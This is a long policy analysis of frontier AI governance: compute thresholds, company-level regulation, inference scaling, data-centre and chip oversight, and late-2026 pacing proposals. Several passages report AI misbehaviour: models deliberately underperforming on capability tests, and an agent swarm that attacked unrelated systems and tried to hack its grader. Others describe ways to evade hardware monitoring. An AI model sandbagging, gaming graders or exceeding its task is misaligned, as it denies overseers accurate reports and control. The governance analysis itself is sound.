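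The size of that group depends on which models regulators rank. If they rank 200 notable models a year, they examine 10 to 20. If they rank 10,000, including every fine-tuned variant, they examine 500 to 1,000. They would also have to score every model before knowing which ones to examine, so an index that included serious capability tests would be expensive. Alder's model would probably make the list, but perhaps only after its release.

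Hooker does not explicitly say what results would change her view, but she would presumably accept a fixed threshold if there were good evidence that particular risks appear at that scale. Continued returns from larger training runs would not provide that evidence, because they are measured as reductions in loss, which do not show whether a particular risk has appeared.

Heim and Koessler reply that the essay pays too little attention to the purpose of thresholds, which is only to select models for a closer look. This addresses complaints about harmless models above the threshold, since a closer look can clear them, but it does little to address worries about dangerous models below the threshold, which aren't selected for that scrutiny.

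### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, reached a similar conclusion in 2024, after OpenAI released o1. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *An Extraordinary Alien* that thresholds based on training compute "are probably going to fail".

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold starts to cover startups, so lawmakers have to raise it. But developers also learn to do more with less compute, so the higher threshold misses models as capable as those that originally worried lawmakers. Ball's example is that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. Ball did accept thresholds as a temporary way to get the four largest companies to talk to the government.

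A late amendment to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, limited it to models that exceeded a compute threshold and also cost more than $100 million to train. When the price of compute halves, $100 million buys twice as many FLOP, so the effective threshold would have risen automatically. This would have protected startups, but it would also have made it easier for efficient, capable models to avoid regulation.

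*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws cover "large AI developers rather than AI models or uses". Its sample statute applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute.

Their main reason is that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the techniques those companies use. OpenAI's spending supports this. Its R&D compute budget was projected to grow by 80% in 2025, so a spending test would have shown growth even though the FLOP count of its final training run fell between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

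A company-level law can also cover risks that no single model creates, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing a valuable algorithm. The risk of theft grows if returns to pretraining fade and algorithms improve quickly, because a thief with the algorithm could then match the leading company without most of its research spending. Regulators would also no longer have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The company would report at regular intervals on new capabilities in any of its systems, and sooner if it was about to make a major change.

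Ball and Ramakrishnan write that compute thresholds make the most sense if training compute is the main determinant of capability. This suggests regulating companies instead when other inputs matter as much as compute. That conclusion would stand even if returns to training compute hold up, though for a different reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models would then pass any threshold set today, but object that too many weaker models would pass it too.

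A company might try to avoid the $1 billion test by splitting itself up. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat businesses under common control as one, and that few companies are large enough to try. The dollar amount would also become outdated. A company spending $200 million a year would pass $1 billion in under three years if its spending grew by 80% annually, OpenAI's projected rate.

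Dangerous models from small developers are a bigger problem, and the two write that "we do not have any very good answer" to it. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Efficiency gains could make the problem of small developers matter within a few years.

### Following the compute to inference

Toby Ord argues that the need for reform depends on where developers use their inference compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he writes that rapid growth in inference at deployment would "derail the current paradigm" of compute thresholds. A later version, GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, uses the milder phrase "potentially undermine".

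Ord offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

By this rule, Alder's base model would need only about 40% more inference compute per answer to match a model pretrained with 10^26 FLOP. With 100 times as much inference compute, it would match one pretrained with 2×10^27 FLOP, over half of what a gigawatt cluster can perform in 90 days. The 0.7 is a rough estimate from a study of board games and from work co-written by Pablo Villalobos. He also helped produce the similar exchange rates given earlier, so the agreement between the figures is weak confirmation. Ord adds that many methods stop improving beyond some amount of inference, although o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the small model o1-mini.

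Inference during training has less predictable effects. A developer could have a model reason at length to write proofs and programs, keep the correct ones, and pretrain the next model on them. This would relieve a shortage of good data and let pretraining keep growing, so thresholds would work much as before.

Ord's other possibility is a loop like the one that trained AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system.

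1. A network suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search program consults the network thousands of times and finds better moves than the network alone would choose.
3. Further training teaches the network to predict what the search found, and the cycle starts again.

Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero could beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. After 40 days, the network played at about the level of a human professional without search, and far beyond any human with it. Ord doesn't know whether a similar loop would work for language models. Most language tasks lack the clear winner that a game of Go has.

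If it did work, capability could rise very quickly inside a company. The training would probably exceed the EU's threshold, but Ord warns that the Act requires oversight only once the model is deployed. This gap is smaller than Ord feared, because companies must notify the Commission and some internal use is covered. Testing and public knowledge could still lag well behind capability.

If inference compute grows mainly at deployment, Ord proposes adding a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. If it grows mainly during training, he proposes requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities. Alder would fall under the second threshold. But most leading developers had adopted reasoning training by 2025, so the extra condition would exclude few of their models, and the rule would work almost like an ordinary threshold of 10^24.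 The second threshold would still be needed even if returns to larger training runs hold, because a model below the main threshold could still reason for longer.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Nicholas Caputo argues that current laws will lose their effect "if the pretraining paradigm ends but rapid AI progress endures", a condition that the gigawatt runs test more directly. The pretraining frontier is the highest capability that developers can reach through larger pretraining runs alone, given limited data, chips and energy. Once progress moves beyond it, Caputo expects more companies to reach the frontier of AI capability by more varied routes, so regulators could no longer rely on knowing who the leaders are.

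The results so far count against the first half of that condition, since pretraining loss kept falling at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Caputo had cited reports of disappointing large runs and an estimate that the world holds about 300 trillion tokens of text, only 20 times what leading models used. If returns hold in gigawatt-scale runs, Caputo's main reason for urgency disappears, though efficient methods already let developers train capable models with less compute than the thresholds specify.

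Caputo proposes greater transparency, more expert regulators, and monitoring of data, inference compute and new algorithms. Monitoring algorithms may be the hardest part because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a rule describing which algorithms are dangerous could itself reveal valuable secrets.

Two proposals from 2026 deal with inference in more detail. Ansari keeps compute thresholds to pick out models, then assesses 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or restricting what happens when a model runs. Fifteen use technology that large providers already have in production. This is good evidence that the components exist, but weaker evidence that they would work against someone trying to evade them. None of the methods was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models, and fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model itself.

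Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, argues that inference settings "must become a governable parameter" alongside a model's weights. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance after training on about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. Under the proposal, developers would declare the largest reasoning budget available per call, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and log the model's reasoning in high-risk uses.

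Testing at the largest budget is clearly better than testing at an ordinary one, and makes sense whether or not returns hold. But a limit per call doesn't cap the total compute used by an agent that makes hundreds of calls, or by a user who generates many answers and keeps the best. Caparelli Piochi notes the problem with agents, but overstates it in suggesting that their inference can far exceed the model's training compute. If an agent makes 1,000 calls and each uses 100 times the 10^15 FLOP of a normal answer, the task takes 10^20 FLOP, about 1/35,000 of the compute used to train R1. The claim is plausible only for many tasks added together. The declarations also work poorly for open-weight models, because users run those on their own hardware.

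### Alder under each rule

| Rule | Does it cover Alder? | What could change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP of pretraining | No | A slightly larger pretraining run |
| 10^25 FLOP of pretraining | Yes | Much more efficient pretraining |
| A tenth of the largest run | Yes, if the largest is 5×10^26 FLOP | A competitor's gigawatt run |
| 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute | Yes | More efficient reinforcement learning |
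| $1 billion of annual R&D spending | Probably | Spending little on experiments |
| $500 million of annual revenue | Only if its products sell | Keeping the model for internal use |
| Capability tests | Yes, if they find the capability | Weak tests or a small inference budget |

Lowering the threshold is the simplest fix, and it may add less work than expected. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028, so a threshold ten times lower would cover about twice as many models. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability would also take about two years longer to fall below the lower threshold.

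Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest run. If the largest is Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP, the cutoff is 5×10^25 and Alder is above it. If a competitor then completes a gigawatt run of 3.4×10^27, the cutoff rises to 3.4×10^26 and Alder falls below it, although its model is as capable as before. This is reasonable for a regulator who wants to follow the frontier, provided that returns hold and the gigawatt model is much better. If the scaling law breaks, Alder's model might be nearly as good as the new one and still not be covered. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which developers tend to keep secret.

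A rule based on cumulative compute covers Alder because its reinforcement learning takes more than 2×10^25 FLOP. If the same result took only 10^25 FLOP, Alder's total would be 9×10^25 and the rule would miss an equally capable model. Epoch AI expects this sort of problem to grow. The sum of pretraining and reasoning-training compute will become a steadily worse guide to capability if reasoning training keeps taking a larger share of the total and each FLOP of it keeps adding more capability than a FLOP of pretraining.

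The sum also depends on definitions. Suppose the lower-compute version of Alder's reinforcement learning followed a failed attempt that used 2×10^25 FLOP. The total is 1.1×10^26 if the failed attempt counts and 9×10^25 if it doesn't. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions of this kind, including what to count when a deployed model keeps learning from its users. Legislators could settle each question, but states might settle them differently.

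Whether the spending test covers Alder depends on how Alder does research. Suppose its final training cost $200 million. If that was about a tenth of its R&D compute budget, as at OpenAI in 2024, Alder spent around $2 billion and the test covers it. If Alder mostly copied published methods and final training took 40% of the budget, it spent $500 million on compute and could stay below the limit. A revenue test would not cover Alder if it had investors but no product.

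Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but they are hard to use as the trigger for regulation. Heim and Koessler note that the tests can be run only during or after training, that they can't easily prove a capability is absent, and that a company or even a model might deliberately underperform on them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a dangerous result is what brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. Regulators therefore need some other rule to determine who must run the tests.

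Combining triggers would cover more of these cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan are open to a law that applies to a company if it either trains a model above 10^26 FLOP or spends more than a set amount, with duties covering everything the company does. Such a law would still cover Alder if its reinforcement learning became more efficient but its research budget stayed high, or if its budget shrank but its cumulative compute stayed above 10^26 FLOP. A small company could still avoid both triggers if it reached Alder's level with a training run costing about $4 million, as much as Magic's largest run, and spent little on anything else. Regulators would probably learn what that company's model could do only after someone tested the released version.

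## Does oversight of large clusters still work?

Cluster oversight is still fairly good at finding the sites that could host the largest training runs, but much worse at establishing what those sites are computing. This weakness matters more if returns to pretraining fade. Leading companies would probably want very large sites whether or not that happens, so regulators would still have large sites to monitor. The longer-term threat to oversight is that better algorithms could let someone train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to attract attention.

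A compute threshold sorts models by their training compute. Cluster oversight applies to the hardware, so it can begin before a training run and cover companies that never report their runs. It could also make thresholds more reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

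### Finding the sites

Large AI data centres produce so much heat that they need conspicuous cooling equipment on the roof or around the buildings. As 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* explains, Epoch AI's researchers identify the cooling units and fans in satellite images and use them to estimate a site's power consumption. They often learn that a site exists from other sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts as starting points.

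By September 2026 the project had grown from its original 13 American sites to 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI can also estimate the computing capacity of sites in China, and puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis.

Much of the other 56% may be in ordinary data centres that the project has not reached yet, rather than hidden ones. But a search that starts from announcements and news is least likely to find a site that someone is trying to conceal. Other researchers would also have trouble reproducing the estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

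Satellite images can show a site's capacity but not how it is being used. For a site in Nebraska, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 megawatts of power for computing equipment and chips equivalent to 199,000 H100s, but marks the site's user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. Electricity use doesn't reveal what the chips are doing either. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity, and a site running at 70% could be training one model, serving millions of customers, or both. As a private organisation, Epoch AI also has no power to enter a building or demand records.

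### Following customers and chips

Cloud providers have much better information. For billing, they already record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are networked. Ansari rates these records as usable for oversight today. But they don't cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself. Each provider also sees only its own customers, and a customer could split its work between providers, so oversight would work much better if providers shared their totals for each customer.

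The executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 had also required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 100 gigabits per second. About 40,000 of the chips in the earlier gigawatt calculation, or 8% of that cluster, would reach 10^20 operations per second.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended US export controls to chips that foreign companies use remotely. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a significant volume of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert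 chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A Blackwell chip doing 2.5×10^15 16-bit operations per second scores 40,000, so the limit is about 300 chips. At 35% utilisation, 300 chips could perform about 2×10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a fifth of the EU's threshold. The rule adds together data centres that operate as a single network, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by using several sites.

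This is a very low limit, but it applies only to customers from particular countries, so the US government learns nothing from it about an American company's training run, however large. The rule also depends on exporters and data centres finding out who really owns their customers. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

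Smuggling would defeat export controls, and the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require checks on where exported chips end up. One option is for the chip to reply to signals from servers at known locations. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay a reply, making the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive faster than the signal travels. The weak point is the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that anyone who extracts the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

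In mid-November, the Senate was still considering whether to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Act, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

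The bill may also permit much weaker checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lists periodic on-site audits as one acceptable method. Rehman objects that a company expecting an audit could move incriminating items before the inspectors arrived. Random inspections would fix that, but even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is.

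### Do the largest runs need a few large sites?

If returns hold, companies that want to lead will keep increasing the size of their runs. Those runs will need a lot of hardware, but it doesn't have to be in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, next to existing gas power plants with spare capacity. The run would perform 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, roughly 15 times as much as the gigawatt cluster described earlier could perform in 90 days.

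The design uses data parallelism, a standard way to divide up training.

1. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes its share of a batch of text.
2. From that share, it calculates how each parameter should change.
3. The sites exchange and combine their results over a ring of optical fibre 4,800 kilometres long.
4. Every site makes the same update to its copy, and the next batch begins.

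In the example, a batch takes about five seconds and the exchange takes less than a quarter of a second. Even if the chips did nothing useful during the exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

The 23-site design weakens the assumption that the largest runs must happen at one site, but it does not show that a company could hide such a run. Each site has 300 to 800 megawatts, at least 11 times the power needed to train Llama 3.1 405B, and the links between sites would have 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Satellites could still find the sites, but to recognise that they belong together, a regulator would need construction permits, network records or a rule like the new export control, which counts linked data centres as one.

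Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get enough power, because a spread-out run has more points of failure and needs more complicated engineering and permits. It expects them to spread out mainly at scales above 10 gigawatts. Regulators therefore have some time before the largest runs stop fitting on one site. But spreading out will become easier if companies shift their compute to reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, which are easier to divide between sites than pretraining.

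Whether secret training over ordinary internet connections becomes practical depends largely on how well a model learns when the sites exchange updates rarely. Companies are publishing research on this question. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, exchanging updates for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would take about 11 minutes, assuming 16 bits per parameter. If the sites had to do this after every five-second batch, their chips would be idle more than 99% of the time. If they could train separately for a day between exchanges, the chips would be idle less than 1% of the time.

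Knowing where the leading companies train would still leave most AI chips unmonitored. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using about 10 to 15%. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, running open-weight models, and systems that recommend videos or products, among other uses.

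The size of the run determines how much this matters. By the same estimate, the world had chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s in operation. A 90-day gigawatt run needs the equivalent of 1.25 million, or 8% of the total. Few organisations could assemble that many, so watching a few companies works for runs of this size. A 90-day run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP needs about 37,000, or 0.2%, which many more organisations could assemble.

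The leading companies' share of the world's compute may grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year while the world's tripled, and that Anthropic's was probably growing even faster. If two companies with a combined 20% share kept growing at OpenAI's rate, they would have 40% after about two and a half years. Oversight of those companies would then cover much more of the world's compute, though they could not outgrow the rest of the industry for long.

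### What is the cluster computing?

If returns to pretraining fade, companies would still use large sites for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers, but a regulator could infer less from a site's size about what is happening inside. The regulator would then have to judge workloads, the jobs the chips are running. If it looked only for one enormous pretraining run, it would miss a company that made most of its progress through many smaller jobs.

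Scher and Thiergart describe checking workloads through compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, and an inspector tests its accuracy, for example by rerunning some of the declared jobs. The data centre then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

The last step is demanding because large clusters can do so much computation. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use 3% of what a gigawatt cluster can do in 90 days, so the inspector would have to account for at least 97% of that capacity to rule out such a run. Ruling out a run of 10^25 FLOP would mean accounting for 99.7%. If better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous, the inspector would have to account for an even larger share.

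An inspector could instead try to recognise jobs from outside signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that automatic classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If an inspector applied a classifier to 1,000 jobs, ten of them training runs, and it was right 95% of the time for both training and other jobs, it would probably find nine or ten of the training runs and raise about 50 false alarms. Researchers have not systematically tested such classifiers against people who disguise their workloads. An inspector also has to tell prohibited training from permitted training, which is harder than telling training from other work.

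Reinforcement learning is especially hard to distinguish from serving customers by measuring a chip's power use, because the model produces its attempts at tasks through inference, much as it does when answering customers. The company uses the results differently, but that difference may not show up in the chip's power use at all.

The same problem affects one of the more promising technical proposals. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another while severely limiting the data that enters or leaves each group. The groups could still serve customers, because text takes up little data, but they could not exchange the large updates that pretraining requires. This should work well against a secret pretraining run. But the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning are also text, so the restricted groups could produce them and send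 them to a smaller, hidden group of chips that updates the model.

More precise methods are years away. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. But they thought developers could design and test one option, a secure processor attached to each chip, in under two years. In April 2026 Ansari still classed counting FLOP on the chip as needing research. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four. If development started in 2026, wide deployment would come between about 2031 and 2034.

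Governments have simpler options within their own borders. They can require a company to show inspectors its code and records, and they can interview employees and protect whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often substitute for missing technology. The missing technology therefore matters most for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, which would want to verify each other's compliance without revealing their best methods or their military systems.

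### The argument of *The Closing Window*

The strongest challenge to cluster oversight is that training may eventually take place outside large clusters. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. Barnett also did the study of 36 pretraining innovations described earlier.

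Barnett starts from a plan for an international halt. States would prohibit training above a compute ceiling, move all AI chips from clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, and track the production of new chips. They would also restrict research that makes the ceiling less effective, such as work on better algorithms or distributed training. People could keep using existing models. Similar monitoring could support a slowdown instead, but Barnett says it would be less useful to governments that accept much lower assurance.

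The ceiling works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and any model that someone can train below the ceiling is safe. Barnett defines danger broadly to include models that could speed up AI research enough to produce a dangerous successor. Algorithmic progress threatens both conditions because it keeps reducing the compute needed for a given capability, while the number of untracked chips may keep rising.

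The table shows how long the first condition might last for a capability that initially needs a 90-day gigawatt run. It assumes that an unmonitored group trains for 90 days on H100s at 35% utilisation and can use the best methods.

| Unmonitored chips | Compute in 90 days (FLOP) | 3-fold yearly efficiency gain | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.7×10^25 | 4.4 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
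| 1,000 | 2.7×10^24 | 6.5 years | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 | 2.7×10^23 | 8.6 years | 4.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 8 | 2.2×10^22 | 10.9 years | 5.2 years | 2.9 years |

If the capability first appears in a run of 10^26 FLOP, a group with 1,000 chips could reach it in 3.3 years with threefold gains or about 11 months with 60-fold gains. The 10^26 case matters because most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that. Both times could be longer, since leading companies keep their best methods secret and some methods help mainly in large runs. A group with very few chips might also lack the memory to train a large model, and Barnett mentions memory limits on unmonitored clusters as a possible defence.

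The urgency comes mostly from how hard these changes are to reverse. Governments can't make people forget an efficient algorithm, and Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to undo. A dangerous model is just as hard to get rid of. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, and the files for the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. A company that deleted its model could not prove that it had deleted every copy.

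Barnett also argues that nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or can tell before training which capabilities a model will have. He recommends acting early on measures that would be useful for many purposes: tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring methods, requiring companies to report capabilities, and opening talks between the United States and China. This is a good argument for relatively cheap preparation but a weaker one for an early halt, because the deadline could also be many years away. Barnett does not recommend an early halt in the paper.

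One reply is that leading developers still benefit from more compute, as their behaviour suggests. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI, even though its training runs were mostly small. If compute keeps giving the leaders an advantage, the first model with a new dangerous capability will probably come from a large, visible cluster. Governments would then have some time to prepare defences before smaller groups could match it.

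That reply addresses the claim that cluster oversight will soon stop reaching the frontier, but Barnett is mainly concerned with models that reach a fixed level of danger. Anthropic's demand for larger clusters is little evidence of how small a cluster could train such a model. A halt would also remove much of the leaders' advantage, since they could no longer train larger models while others caught up. The plan therefore depends heavily on restricting research, which may be its weakest part. If many innovations need only a few chips, as Barnett's earlier study suggests, inspectors would have to monitor researchers as well as hardware.

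### Lowering the ceiling over time

Proposals for an international pause aim to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, so they have to lower their compute thresholds as algorithms improve. Under Barnett's plan, states must lower the threshold once someone could train a dangerous model below it. EU lawmakers can consider raising their threshold instead, because they want to follow the most advanced models.

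*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to choose the new number. An expert panel would meet regularly and compare models on a broad set of capability tests. If a developer reached a given score with less compute than before, the panel could lower the ceiling. For example, if a result that once took 10^25 FLOP now took 2.5×10^24, the panel might cut the ceiling to a quarter of its previous level.

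But the panel learns of the improvement only after someone has trained the more efficient model, so if the ceiling had been just low enough to prevent a dangerous model, the cut would come too late. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin, mainly because capability tests are imprecise, but the delay between reviews also requires one. If efficiency improves g-fold a year and the panel meets every y years, the ceiling has to start at least g^y times lower than the danger level. With annual reviews, the minimum margin is threefold at the slower rate and 60-fold at the faster one. Meeting every three months would cut the 60-fold margin to less than threefold, provided that the panel heard about improvements immediately.

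States would also have to monitor smaller clusters. In 90 days, about 3,700 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP, 370 could perform 10^24, and 37 could perform 10^23. Finding every cluster of 3,700 chips would be a large task, but inspectors might manage it if they also had sales records. To find clusters of 37 chips, they would have to check university departments and small companies, and satellite images would be almost useless.

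## Should limits rest on pretraining loss or on capability?

Unlike a fixed compute limit, a limit on pretraining loss would tighten automatically as algorithms improve. But it would leave developers free to improve their models through reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and larger teams of agents. A limit on measured capability would cover more of those gains, though test scores are harder to predict than loss before a training run. The two limits would probably work better together, and both need an outside body with access to the models.

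Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has argued for limits based partly on pretraining loss, while Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has argued for measuring capability instead. Their disagreement is part of a wider debate about pacing that grew rapidly in September 2026.

### What companies have committed to

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the grader that scored its work. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He added that less severe incidents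 had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

His plan has three steps.

1. Embedded evaluators: each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
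3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The essay commits Anthropic to the embedded evaluators but nobody to the rest. Amodei wrote that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

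In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He outlines legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), and pacing. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hopes to formalise them. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

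The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies but is less specific about slowing down. President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Trump also ordered the government that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), it has four layers of controls and audits and leaves open the possibility of later legislation.

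"Morally binding" means that a company could break the accord without breaking the law, because the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Writing for the news outlet Axios, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But the accord gave later proposals something to build on. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented loss limits as a way to further the accord's goal of common safety standards.

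Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to self-regulation. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed to slow it. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Karpf's concern applies equally to a limit that OpenAI designs, and is a good reason to have someone else choose the measure and check the results, whichever measure is used.

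### How a loss limit would work

Pachocki proposed in the November post that developers agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard. (Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so a loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1.) One possible standard is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once developers met the standard, they would move on to the next limit. Pachocki also wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to test the arguments for their safety.

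This proposal for an industry standard leaves the first limit and the exact milestone unsettled. The milestone may be harder to define. Anyone with the model and the test data can calculate a loss, but developers who want to move on could easily persuade themselves that their monitoring is good enough.

Pachocki chose loss because he thinks of pretraining as training a compressor. A model that predicts text well can store it in less space, since it needs to record only what it failed to predict. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to about 1.3 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 1.1 bits. He thinks surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression, no matter how much of the research is done by AI.

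The model with a loss of 0.76 had begun to produce major new mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them. That is probably the best argument for a loss limit, because capability tests detect only the abilities that someone thought to test. Loss gives at least a rough warning that a model is outside the range anyone has experience with.

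Pretraining loss depends on algorithms as well as compute, so a cap on loss is also a cap on effective compute. As algorithms become more efficient, the largest training run allowed under a loss cap shrinks. For example, if a compute cap and a loss cap both initially allow a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and efficiency triples each year, then after one year the loss cap allows only about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while the compute cap still allows 10^26.

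| Years after the start | Effective compute possible under the compute cap | Largest training run possible under the loss cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3×10^26 | 3.3×10^25 |
| 2 | 9×10^26 | 1.1×10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7×10^27 | 3.7×10^24 |

The compute cap allows a better model every year unless regulators keep lowering it, while the loss cap stays equally strict without revision. A commentator who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, said of Pachocki's proposal that loss is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR also welcomed the publication of OpenAI's losses and called perplexity a natural metric to track and to limit in many possible pacing schemes.

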